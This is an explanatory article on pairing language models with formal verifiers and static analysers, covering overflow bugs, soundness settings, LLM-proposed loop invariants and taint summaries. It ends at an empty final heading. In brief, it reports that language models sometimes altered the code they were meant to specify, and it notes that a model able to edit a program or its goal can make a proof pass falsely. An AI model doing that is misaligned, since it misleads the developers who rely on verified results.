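# Language models and formal verification in reasoning about code: what can be trusted and what must be checked

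## How a language model and a formal verifier each reason about code

Software developers often need to know what code does for every possible input, but they can run it on only a few. Two kinds of tool can help by examining the code. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge quantities of text and code, takes the source and produces a description in ordinary English. A formal verifier translates the source into logic and tries to prove that a stated property holds for all inputs. The language model accepts almost any code and any question, but its answers are sometimes wrong. A proof from the verifier guarantees that the property holds, but someone must first write that property in logic. Researchers have combined the two tools in several ways, which differ mainly in which steps a tool checks and which the user must trust.

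A short Java method shows the difference:

```java
int midpoint(int a, int b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

Suppose a language model describes this method as "returns the midpoint of a and b". This description is a *semantic summary*, a short account of what code does, in prose or in logic, that people or tools use in place of the code. The summary is right for small numbers such as 4 and 10, which give 7. But a 32-bit Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. When a sum passes that limit, Java subtracts 2³² from it and gives no warning. If a and b are both 2,147,483,647, the true sum is 4,294,967,294, Java stores −2, and the method returns −1. Bien's *Java 8* includes a passing unit test which shows that adding the largest `int` to itself gives −2.

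Careful people have made this mistake too. In *Extra, Extra*, a post on Google's research blog, Bloch (2006) reported that he had put the same line into the binary search of Java's standard library, where the two numbers are positions in an array. It stayed there for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The error appears only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same bug in a program he had proved correct. Bentley wrote that the line "sets m to the average of l and u". This semantic summary is wrong for the same reason as the model's.

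### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

A verifier needs a program and a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. The specification usually consists of a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must hold of the result. For the midpoint method, the precondition could allow any two 32-bit integers, and the postcondition could require the result to equal (a + b) / 2 in ordinary arithmetic, with any fraction dropped. In the Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for annotating Java code, programmers write the precondition after the keyword `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`.

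Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, describe what happens next: the verifier turns the annotated program into logical proof obligations and sends them to an *SMT solver*. The letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories. Such a solver, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, define it, determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula over data such as numbers, bit-vectors and arrays. The verifier typically uses it to look for a failure. For the midpoint method, it asks whether there are 32-bit integers a and b with

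wrap(a + b) / 2 ≠ (a + b) / 2

Here wrap(x) = ((x + 2³¹) mod 2³²) − 2³¹ is the number that Java stores for a sum x, and both divisions drop the fraction. If the solver finds such a pair, anyone can confirm that it is a counterexample by running the method on it. If the solver establishes that no such pair exists, the verifier has a proof that the postcondition holds for all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

The documentation of SBV, a Haskell library that passes questions like this to SMT solvers, uses the same bug as an example. It assumes that `low` is at least 0 and `high` is at least `low`. The solver returned a failing case in which `low` is 2,147,475,456, `high` is 2,147,483,646 and the computed midpoint is −4,097. For Bloch's repair, `low + (high - low) / 2`, the solver found no overflow and proved the result correct. The proof depends on the assumption about `low` and `high`. If `low` is −2,147,483,648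 and `high` is 2,147,483,647, the subtraction overflows and the repaired line returns −2,147,483,648 instead of 0.

A verifier sometimes returns no answer, because it runs out of time or because the specification leaves out something the proof needs. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, asked language models to write JML specifications and counted "unknown" separately from failure. Most of the unknowns came from specifications with too little detail, since the programs were small enough for the verifier to handle.

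Loops are difficult for a verifier because it generally cannot tell in advance how many times a loop will run. Some verifiers require the programmer to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Others, such as CBMC, a verifier for C programs, unroll the loop a fixed number of times and check only those passes. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) includes a small locking program in which CBMC finds no bug when it unrolls the loop once but finds one when it unrolls the loop twice. A tool of this type should therefore report "unknown" when it has found no error but has not covered every possible pass. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a tutorial for another C verifier, gives this rule.

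### What soundness covers

A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false property, given its stated assumptions. Those assumptions matter because the verifier reasons about a mathematical representation of the program, not the running program.

KeY, a verifier for Java, by default treats Java's integers as mathematical integers with no upper limit. KeY's developers label this default unsound in their list of options and warn that it allows proofs of properties that fail in real Java. They keep it because the proofs are often easier. Under this setting, "wrap" disappears from the formula above, both sides become identical, and the summary "returns the midpoint" can be proved. The manual for KeY 2.10 describes two other settings, which change the result. The table assumes that the postcondition uses ordinary arithmetic throughout.

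| How the verifier treats `int` | Setting in KeY | Verdict on "returns the midpoint" |
|---|---|---|
| Integers without limit | `arithmeticSemanticsIgnoringOF` (default) | True, although false in Java |
| Integers without limit, plus a check that every result fits in 32 bits | `arithmeticSemanticsCheckingOF` | No proof, because the sum may not fit |
| 32-bit integers that wrap around | `javaSemantics` | False when a = b = 2,147,483,647 |

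All three rows use the same Java method and the same English sentence. A check can't be more reliable than the representation of the program it uses.

The arithmetic used to interpret the specification can also cause problems. OpenJML, another Java verifier, by default reads specifications in unlimited arithmetic and warns about any operation in the code that might overflow, so it would flag the midpoint bug. But a user can switch both the code and the specification to wrap-around arithmetic. The postcondition "the result equals (a + b) / 2" then holds even for the two largest integers, because the method's result and the formula both come to −1. The proof is valid in real Java, but it shows only that the code matches a specification that overflows in the same way.

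A verifier can also report success because it had nothing to check. When Kroening and colleagues ran CBMC on a C function that computes absolute values, CBMC reported "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". The function contained no assertions, so CBMC had no conditions to prove. After they switched on the overflow check, CBMC reported a failure for the input −2,147,483,648, whose absolute value doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer.

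### What a language model's answer rests on

A language model produces text that is likely given the code in front of it and the patterns it learned in training. It can answer a question about a Java program without deriving the answer from the rules of Java, and the names in the code strongly influence what it says. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed the variables and functions in programs without changing what the programs did, using either neutral placeholders such as `func0` or names from unrelated code. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative or misleading, and the models' outputs often shifted towards what the false names suggested. Prompting and fine-tuning did not remove the effect. The models tested were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the size of the effect may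 not carry over to current systems. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives an example of a related failure, in which a model given code with obscured names described the program line by line instead of explaining its purpose.

In the midpoint example, the method's name alone is almost enough to write the summary. Misu and colleagues rename every class to `Solution` and every method to `solve()` before testing a model, so that it must work from the code.

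Human readers rely on names too, because most names are accurate. The midpoint method's name correctly describes what the programmer intended. The code departs from that intention only at inputs nobody had in mind, and a reader who starts from the intention is unlikely to look for them. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test of this kind on three leading models of late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The task was to translate a C function that adds one to an `int` into Python. All three models wrote `return n + 1`, and none pointed out that overflow is undefined in C, whereas Python's integers grow to fit the result. Newer models may well catch an example this simple. But a fluent sentence looks the same whether or not the model considered the edge cases, and as Zhang and colleagues note, a model's output is not guaranteed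 to be correct.

A language model can use evidence that a conventional verifier cannot. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) gives an invented example of a program that receives a payment request, parses it with one outside library and checks its signature with another. The source code of both libraries is unavailable, so whether the program is safe has to be judged from the libraries' documentation, security advisories for the installed versions, and which fields the signature covers. A language model can read all of this and give a reasoned opinion, though Mitchell and Wang have yet to build and test their system. They contrast this use with the more common "generate-and-check" arrangement, in which the model proposes something formal and a verifier accepts or rejects it, so the argument for correctness does not depend on the model.

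### The chain from code to action

A system that combines a language model with a verifier typically works as a chain of steps. The model reads source code, someone turns its interpretation into a formal artifact such as a specification, a tool checks the artifact, and a person or program acts on the result. The *trusted part* of the chain is whatever must be correct for the conclusion to hold but is not checked.

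Nothing separately checks the model's reading of the source code. A developer who acts directly on the sentence "returns the midpoint" is trusting the model's whole judgement about the code.

Turning that sentence into a specification requires decisions that the English leaves open, such as how to round, whether inputs can be negative, and which arithmetic to use. Often a model makes these decisions too. The verifier will reject a formula with a syntax error, but it cannot compare the formula with what the developer wanted. It will even accept the postcondition `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools that do not use language models produced the rest. In the whole set, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% of cases a language model had altered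 the code it was supposed to describe. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that the part of the job that has to stay human is confirming that the formal statement is the one people meant.

The check is the step best protected against error, but it still requires trust in the verifier, its solver and its settings. Some systems keep the part that must be trusted very small. Lean, a programming language also used to write mathematical proofs, checks each step of every proof with a compact program called a kernel. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that trusting a result in Lean means trusting only the kernel. Programmers have also written independent kernels, and disagreements between them expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone, according to a presentation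 (Lean, 2026). These safeguards don't detect a theorem that models the program's integers incorrectly.

Finally, a developer can rely on a verifier's verdict only where the proof's precondition holds. The original midpoint method is correct for all inputs whose sum fits in 32 bits, and a verifier can prove that. But the proof doesn't cover using the method to search an array of 1.5 billion elements, and no tool will flag that use unless it also checks the code that calls the method. A much larger proof has a similar limit. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem covers only data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. This limit came from the way Claude built the proof, and users with larger files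 have no guarantee.

People also act on a model's reading of code that no verifier has checked. Trail of Bits describes a case in which a user asked Claude to diagnose a crash in one of the company's tools. Claude blamed a recursive function, rewrote it and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The crash stopped, but the tool now produced empty output. The function hadn't caused the crash, since its inputs never made it recurse more than a few levels. The cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a system that ignores capitalisation. A human reviewer and unit tests caught Claude's mistake.

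Some companies have removed the human reviewer. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses the security software company StrongDM, where a team announced in February 2026 that AI agents write, test and ship its code without any human reading it. The volume of code also adds pressure to drop human review. In February 2026 de Moura put the AI-written share of new code at Google and Microsoft at 25–30%. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace.

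Proofs have become much easier to produce. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases, written with almost no human labour, and the work uncovered bugs in a drone autopilot. Easier proofs make it practical to check far more code, but they don't ensure that the theorems state the right properties. An agent could still prove the midpoint method correct over unlimited integers, and a proof checker would rightly accept the proof.

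## The model proposes, the verifier decides

Once a person has settled on a program and its specification, a language model can help prove that the program does what was specified, without the user having to trust the model. The model supplies only a hint, most often a loop invariant. The verifier checks whether the hint is true and whether it completes the proof. A bad hint wastes time, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false result.

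### Three checks on a loop invariant

This loop adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1:

```c
s = 0;
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    s = s + i;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is s = n(n − 1)/2. Assume for now that integers have no upper limit. The verifier can't try every n, so it needs an invariant, and it asks an SMT solver to confirm three things about it:

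1. The invariant is true at the start, when s and i are both 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. If the invariant and i < n are true before a pass, the invariant is true afterwards.
3. It is strong enough at the end. The invariant and i ≥ n together imply the postcondition.

The first two checks form a proof by induction, so they cover any number of passes.

Suppose the model proposes "s = i(i − 1)/2 and i ≤ n". At the start, both sides of the equation are 0, and 0 ≤ n by the precondition. During a pass, s becomes i(i − 1)/2 + i, which equals i(i + 1)/2, and i becomes i + 1. Putting the new i into the formula also gives i(i + 1)/2, so the equation still holds. Because i was below n before the pass, it is at most n afterwards. When the loop ends, i ≥ n and i ≤ n, so i = n and the equation becomes the postcondition.

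Suppose the model mistakenly proposes s = i(i + 1)/2. The first check still succeeds, since both sides are 0. But a pass through the loop changes s to (i² + 3i)/2, while the formula requires (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, or (i² + 3i + 2)/2. The new value is always 1 too small, so the verifier rejects the proposal. For example, the first pass leaves s = 0 and i = 1, where the formula requires s = 1.

A true invariant can also fail a check. Without "i ≤ n", the equation s = i(i − 1)/2 passes the first two checks but not the third. The solver can return n = 3, i = 5 and s = 10, values that satisfy the equation but end the loop with the wrong sum. The program never reaches that state, but the shortened invariant doesn't rule it out.

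The precondition matters as well. If n is −1, the loop never runs and s stays 0, but the formula n(n − 1)/2 gives 1. Language models sometimes overlook the possibility that a loop never runs. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 for invariants for a C loop that sums an array in aerospace software. Both models proposed that i stays between 0 and the array's recorded length, which is false at the start if that length is negative. GPT-4o still got it wrong when prompted to consider the case where the loop is not entered.

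### Why a wrong hint cannot produce a false proof

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this arrangement is sound. In their tool, the verifier checks whether each proposed invariant holds in every execution of the program. It also checks whether the target property holds if it assumes the invariant, ignoring any execution that breaks it.

If both answers are yes, the assumption excluded no executions, so the property holds for the original program. If the second answer is a definite no, the property is false for the original program too, because an assumption can remove executions but not add them. Otherwise, Quokka gives no verdict. This reasoning holds for any proposed invariant, even a random one.

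The idea goes back to *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023), which sets out formal rules for combining a language model with a verifier and proves them sound. Lemur treats each of the model's proposals as an assumption until the verifier proves it. If the verifier can't prove a useful proposal directly, Lemur makes it a new goal and can ask the model for further hints.

In one example from the Lemur paper, x starts at 0 and grows by 4 on each pass through a loop, and the task is to prove that x is never 30. In SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, 19 of 24 tools failed on a similar task. A model might first propose that x is even, which is true but doesn't rule out 30. Lemur then prompts it for a stronger invariant, and "x is divisible by 4" does rule out 30. GPT-4 consistently found this invariant even though the program contains no division or remainder operation.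 Many conventional tools tend to miss it because they build invariants only from operators and values that appear in the program.

Lemur with GPT-4 solved 107 of 133 small programs, while the C verifier ESBMC alone solved 68. It also solved 25 of 47 harder competition tasks, while ESBMC and another verifier, UAutomizer, solved one each. The second comparison favours Lemur because its developers chose tasks that neither verifier had solved within ten minutes.

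### VeriBMC, phase by phase

Lemur sent its programs to OpenAI's models over the internet. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriBMC, which runs downloadable models on a local machine, so an organisation can keep its source code private. VeriBMC calls the model only for problems left unsolved by methods that need less computation.

Phase 0 runs ESBMC on the program alone. If ESBMC proves the property or finds a violation, VeriBMC stops.

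Phase 1 still uses no language model. VeriBMC lists every simple comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant from the loop, and ESBMC runs the first two checks on each. VeriBMC then combines the comparisons that passed and tries to prove the property with them. For the sum loop above, this phase could find i ≤ n but not s = i(i − 1)/2, because i(i − 1)/2 is neither a variable nor a constant.

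In phase 2, VeriBMC prompts the model for an invariant. The prompt lists what ESBMC has so far proved, disproved or been unable to decide. If a proposal fails as a whole, VeriBMC splits it into parts, keeps those that pass the first two checks, and retries the proof with everything it has collected.

Pirzada and colleagues illustrate this with a short program in which x starts at 1 and y can start with any value. While x is at most 10, each pass of the loop sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The assertion to prove is that y is below 10 when the loop ends.

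Phase 1 finds that x ≥ 1, which isn't enough to prove the assertion. In Phase 2 the model might propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The first part is false, because y can start with any value, but the second part passes, and VeriBMC can use it to complete the proof. After the loop x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x is at most 0 and the assertion holds.

Pirzada and colleagues started with 520 problems and removed 21 in which overflow was unavoidable, leaving 499. They tested five models with four strategies. VeriBMC ran with or without its symbolic help (Phase 1 and the splitting of proposals), and it prompted the model either in one style (ordinary prompting) or with a "tree of thoughts", which tries four styles and continues with the best two. The table gives the number of problems solved with ordinary prompting.

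| Model | Without symbolic help | With symbolic help, best of three runs | With symbolic help, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 | 336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 | 350 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 | 381 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | 424 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 | 429 |

Llama's headline gain, from 307 problems solved to 342, is the difference between a single run without symbolic help and the best of three runs with it. Using the average of the three runs, the gain is 29 problems, which is still substantial. GPT-OSS-120B gained almost nothing, since two of its three runs with symbolic help solved 428 problems, the same number as without it. The stronger model found the simple comparisons by itself. Choosing a better model mattered more than adding symbolic help, since GPT-OSS-120B without help solved 86 more problems than Llama's best run with it. The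 tree of thoughts lowered the number of problems solved in nine of ten comparisons.

Across all models and strategies, ESBMC alone solved 114 problems and Phase 1 solved another 75. A further 248 needed the language model, and 62 remained unsolved. The problems are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. This could inflate the number solved, but it can't produce false proofs, because ESBMC checks a remembered invariant like any other.

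The treatment of integers is a more serious limit. Each total in the table's first two columns of results includes between 9 and 14 problems that ESBMC could prove only with unlimited integers, and Pirzada and colleagues did not check for overflow in this evaluation. Overflow matters in the sum loop, for example, because with 32-bit integers, s overflows once n reaches 65,537. ESBMC can check for overflow if the user turns on that option.

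### Telling the model what went wrong

When a proof fails, a tool can report only the failure or add details that may explain it. These details don't always help the model. Pirzada and colleagues added ESBMC's counterexamples to the prompt and found no improvement, and smaller models often did worse.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, look for the mistake in the model's reasoning. In one example, j counts from 1 to m, and each pass either adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it. The task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but it left out the upper limit j ≤ m + 1, the same gap as a missing "i ≤ n" in the sum loop. When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the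 good bound on a with −m ≤ a ≤ m, which fails the second check.

Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to write a proof of the check that failed. A separate model session translates the key steps into logical implications, and an SMT solver tests each one. In this example, the model had inferred j = m + 1 from j > m, which doesn't follow. LORIS reported that step, and the model added the missing limit.

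With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs. For 140 of these, the model's first proposal failed in all five runs. Extra attempts without any explanation might have solved some of the 140. But two earlier tools that give the model counterexamples, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409 programs with the same model and the same limits on time and text. This suggests that the explanation helps, but the comparison doesn't measure how much, because the tools also differ in other ways.

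The translation into logic is unreliable. Li and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps and judged 90 of them faithful to the model's proof. A bad translation only misdirects the model's next guess, because Frama-C, another verifier for C, makes the final check on the invariant itself. An error rate of one in six would be too high if LORIS used the translated argument as its proof. Feedback on single steps also did little when the model's account of the whole loop was wrong. In one program, a branch that reverses the sign of y can never run. GPT-4.1's reasoning treated the branch as reachable, and after feedback the model tried to repair its reasoning about negative values of y.

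Faults are harder to locate in programs with several loops, because a check on one loop may fail when a fact about another is missing. In bubble sort, the outer loop's invariant is that the first part of the array is in order. The verifier can't show that a pass preserves this unless the inner loop has the right invariants about the element being moved. They must state that the elements from that one onwards are in order and that nothing to its left exceeds anything to its right.

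*InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) finds such facts by working backwards. It computes the *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition before a piece of code that guarantees a given result after it. The model compares this condition with the invariants it has and works out which loop should supply the missing fact. InvWeaver solved 72 of 82 problems with several loops, while the next best tool solved 40. Across all 152 problems, with GPT-5.5, it solved 140, compared with 110 when the model was told only which checks had failed. *LimICE* (2026) takes a related approach, building the invariant from a sequence of smaller lemmas and using the progress of the proof to guide the model.

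Wei and colleagues argue that better models make elaborate repair unnecessary. Quokka only prompts a model for invariants and tests them. When both tools used GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 24 of the hard tasks from Lemur's evaluation within 500 seconds, while Lemur solved 20. Quokka was also faster. The VeriBMC results for strong models also support this argument. But InvWeaver solved 30 more problems with detailed feedback, using a newer model than either study used, so the need for feedback probably depends on how hard the programs are as well as on the model.

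Quokka's larger test also shows that a model can help only a little when the verifier is already good. Of 866 programs, Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 21 that UAutomizer alone couldn't solve in 60 seconds. With 500 seconds, the number fell to one. Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases that had timed out and found only seven wrong invariants. In 19 cases the model had repeated the property to be proved, which passes the third check automatically but leaves all the difficulty in the second.

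### Checked candidate generation

Loop invariants are one use of a more general pattern, in which a model produces something that would take an expert a long time to write and a tool checks it automatically. Woods and Dodds, who work at the formal methods company Galois, call this *checked candidate generation* in *Small, Reliable Ways to Use LLMs*.

Woods and Dodds also give an example that involves no invariants. Automatic translators from C to Rust expand macros, which are short names for longer pieces of code, and the result can be almost unreadable. One 4,000-line C program became 24,000 lines of Rust. Woods and Dodds used GPT-4 to put the short names back, then checked that the compiler's internal version of the program was the same before and after the change.

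A newer study, *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), uses the pattern to test models including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5. The models write equivalence proofs, and a step verifier and an SMT solver check them. In one version of the test, a model gets up to two rounds of feedback.

The check can be a test instead of a proof, but a test gives the user a weaker guarantee. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes CNnotator, a tool that has a model write formal annotations describing how each function in a C project uses memory. CNnotator then constructs memory states that satisfy the annotation's precondition and runs the function on them. OpenAI's o3 produced annotations that passed for 28 of 31 functions on the first attempt, and for 30 within three attempts. A wrong annotation could still pass if the tests missed the inputs that expose it. The annotation language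 also supports proofs, but CNnotator didn't use them because they would have required loop invariants.

### What the arrangement requires

The method needs a specification, because without a postcondition the third check has nothing to test. Wu, Cao and colleagues formalised 85 textbook algorithms and exercises by hand, so the model only had to supply the invariants. Yang and colleagues' tool, SESpec, can generate specifications when the user has no particular property in mind. The verifier can confirm that such a specification is true of the code, but a trivial one such as `ensures true` would also pass.

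The method also needs a verifier that can handle the language and the program. Frama-C's proof component lacks built-in support for memory allocated at run time, which makes linked lists and similar structures difficult to verify. Most of the problems in the VeriBMC evaluation are programs with a single loop over whole numbers. These results provide little evidence about how the method would perform on large industrial systems, which also use features such as concurrency and floating-point arithmetic.

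Failure to find a proof is not evidence of a bug. According to Galois, CNnotator may find no valid annotation because the function is unsafe, because the model missed an annotation that exists, or because the annotation language can't express why the function is safe. In the sample of 50 timeouts from Quokka, the property was false in only six. VeriBMC therefore returns "unknown" when it runs out of attempts. A counterexample doesn't always show a bug either. The state n = 3, i = 5, s = 10 shows that an invariant for the sum loop is too weak, but no run of the program reaches that state. To demonstrate a bug, a counterexample must start from a permitted input and follow the program's steps.

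Finally, the guarantee holds only if the program and the goal stay fixed. A model that can edit either one can make the proof succeed by changing what it proves. Lemur's rules never alter the program, and InvWeaver never lets the model repair the program's precondition or postcondition. Even a hint can change the program by accident. In C, `x == 3` tests whether x is 3, but `x = 3` sets x to 3 and counts as true. If a tool inserted the second as an invariant, the verifier would check a different program. Quokka therefore rejects any proposed invariant that contains an assignment.

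## Where the model's reading of code is accepted as fact

Quokka can safely take an invariant from any source, because a verifier checks it before anything depends on it. Other tools accept a model's statement about code as fact without that check. Most of them include a static analyser, a program that warns of possible bugs in source code without running it.

The model usually describes library functions to the analyser, judges whether the program can follow a given path, or discards warnings that look wrong. A mistake in any of these tasks can raise a false alarm or hide a real bug. A false alarm wastes the time of the developer who looks at it, but a hidden bug is never looked at because it doesn't appear in the analyser's output.

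| The model's job | Mistake that hides a real bug | Mistake that raises or keeps a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Describing library functions | Leaves out a way that data can travel | Includes a way that data never travels |
| Judging a path | Calls a possible path impossible | Calls an impossible path possible |
| Discarding warnings | Discards a correct warning | Keeps an incorrect warning |

### Describing libraries to an analyser

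*Taint analysis* follows data from *sources*, such as a form on a website or a file of passwords, to *sinks*, where the data could do harm. In this invented Java example, a visitor to a website could type part of a database command instead of a name:

```java
String name = request.getParameter("name");
String query = Queries.findUser(name);
database.run(query);
```

An analyser needs three facts to warn about this: `getParameter` is a source, `run` is a sink, and text passed to `findUser` can end up in its result. If the source code of `findUser` is missing or too large to analyse, the third fact has to come from a summary. If any of the three is left out, the analyser gives no warning. Conversely, if `findUser` only returns one of a few fixed queries, a summary stating that the visitor's text can reach the result produces a false alarm.

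IRIS, a tool by Li, Dutta and Naik (2025), uses a model to supply the labels. *vEcho* (2026), a paper on a later tool, describes how IRIS works. The model first reads a project's library functions and labels sources and sinks. CodeQL, a widely used analyser that searches code with queries, then scans the project using those labels. Finally, the model decides whether each path that CodeQL reports is a false positive.

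*Less Is More* (2026) reports that IRIS with GPT-4 detected 55 vulnerabilities on CWE-Bench-Java, a set of known vulnerabilities in Java projects, while CodeQL alone detected 27. IRIS also had fewer false positives. IRIS's last step can only remove reports, so the extra detections must come from the model's labels and the queries built on them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may label more accurately.

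Nobody proved IRIS's labels correct, but the alternative, CodeQL's built-in list, was also incomplete. A tool that only adds labels to an existing list still finds every bug that the list exposes. The added labels can reveal more bugs but may also raise more false alarms, though IRIS avoided that increase on this benchmark.

A second team tested IRIS's labels on 132 Java vulnerabilities, more than half of them from IRIS's own benchmark. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) compares these labels with CodeQL's, and CodeQL's queries with queries a model wrote in the team's tool, MoCQ. The model's queries did better than CodeQL's with either set of labels. The paper concludes that better labels and better queries help in different ways.

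Giving the model a larger job does not always help. *Less Is More* describes QLCoder, in which a model writes complete CodeQL queries. All of its queries compiled, but only 53.4% succeeded on CWE-Bench-Java. The compiler can confirm that a query is well formed, but not that it finds the vulnerability. QLCoder did worse when its agent could compile and run queries without limit, because it overused the option.

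Other designs add some checking. AdaTaint, the tool described in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), has a model infer labels from a project's functions, documentation and commit history, then tests those labels against facts and constraints from the program. Summaries of how data moves through a function allow a stronger check, because the code itself determines whether they are right.

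*Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) describes such a check, built for Go programs at Amazon Web Services. A model generates a candidate summary, and the tool tries to prove that the summary omits no flows. In the paper's example, the function `ProcessReq` receives a web request and a logger, writes the request to the log, and returns an error value if there is nothing to write. The model's summary contains one flow, from the request to the log.

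The summary is sound only if three other flows are impossible: from the request to the error value, from the log to the error value, and from the log back into the request. The tool quickly rules out the first two, because the error value is always a constant. Its first attempt to rule out the third fails, because the function that parses the request is complicated and the tool's memory analysis is too coarse to show that parsing leaves the request unchanged.

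The tool then works out what conditions the functions inside `ProcessReq` must meet for the summary to hold. The parsing function may pass any part of the request into its result, because that result goes only to the log, which the summary allows. The logging function must not write to the request, and a simple check of memory use proves that it doesn't. The tool thus shows that the summary is sound without tracing data through the complicated parser.

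Kishor and colleagues tested 97 model-written summaries from six large Go codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the methods they covered. They also analysed 16 security properties of the form "data from this source never reaches that sink". With the summaries, the analyser proved nine properties on which it had previously run out of time.

The proof shows only that a summary omits no flows. A summary in which every input flows to every output is always sound, because it can't omit any, but it would cause many false alarms. Kishor and colleagues therefore measured false alarms separately and found no increase over the analyser without summaries.

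Their guarantee assumes that the program has no data races (threads accessing the same memory without coordination) and avoids Go's unsafe memory operations and reflection, which lets a program inspect and change its own data at run time. It doesn't cover information revealed only by which branch the program takes. For example, the error value of `ProcessReq` reveals whether the request was empty, but the analysis treats it as untainted because no text from the request was copied into it. The tool must also recheck every summary when the application changes.

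No similar proof is available for many source labels. Whether a string is secret, or whether a website visitor can be trusted to supply it, depends on how people use the program and may not be clear from the code alone.

### Judging whether a path can occur

An analyser can rule out many false alarms by considering every combination of branches separately, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe this as a trade-off between precision and scale, which is particularly hard for code as large as the Linux kernel. Their tool, LLift, starts from an analyser's reports of variables the kernel may use before giving them a value. A model then answers questions about whether the program can follow the reported path.

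A small C function shows what such a judgement involves:

```c
int share(int total, int n) {
    int k = n;
    if (n > 10)
        k = n - 10;
    if (total < 0)
        return 0;
    return total / k;
}
```

This function can divide by zero. Two paths reach the division. If n is above 10, k is n − 10, which is at least 1, so the division is safe. If n is 10 or less, k equals n, and the program fails when n is 0.

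*Symbolic execution* is the conventional way to find this bug. It collects the conditions along each path into a formula and passes that formula to an SMT solver. For the first path, the formula is

n > 10 ∧ k = n − 10 ∧ total ≥ 0 ∧ k = 0

The solver proves that no values satisfy the formula for the first path. For the second path, the formula is n ≤ 10 ∧ k = n ∧ total ≥ 0 ∧ k = 0, and the solver returns n = 0 and, for example, total = 5. Running `share(5, 0)` confirms the bug.

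AutoBug (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) keeps the division into paths but replaces the solver with a language model. For each path it produces a *slice*, which is ordinary code cut down to the statements that matter. The slice for the second path of `share` would leave out `k = n - 10` and `return 0`. The model reads the slice and judges whether the error can happen. AutoBug doesn't translate the code into logic, so it can handle operations that a solver's language can't express well.

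The model relies on what Li, Meng and Duck call "probabilistic inference" instead of the strict deduction of a theorem prover, so its answers can be wrong. If the model wrongly decides that k can't be 0 on the second path, AutoBug misses the bug. If it wrongly decides that k can be 0 on the first path, AutoBug reports a bug that doesn't exist. Splitting the program makes each question smaller but doesn't check the model's answers.

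Asking a model smaller questions, about one path through the code at a time, does help. Li, Meng and Duck tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found this approach especially useful for small models that run on ordinary computers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on competition programs and real repositories, and found that models with stronger reasoning abilities did not always judge paths better than weaker ones. Many of the judgements were correct, and they helped to improve test coverage on real software.

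A tool that runs the program is less exposed to the model's mistakes. ConcoLLMic, the prototype in *Agentic Concolic Execution*, uses a model to summarise the conditions on a path in ordinary English and reason about them. Concolic execution combines this reasoning with actual runs on specific inputs. If the model wrongly predicts that an input will reach some piece of code, the run reveals the error, and the tool has wasted only one attempt. But if the model wrongly rules out a path, the tool may never test it.

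On 12 real programs, ConcoLLMic covered 115% to 233% more code than conventional symbolic executors such as KLEE, and it found 11 new vulnerabilities. These figures don't measure how often the model judged a path correctly.

### Discarding warnings

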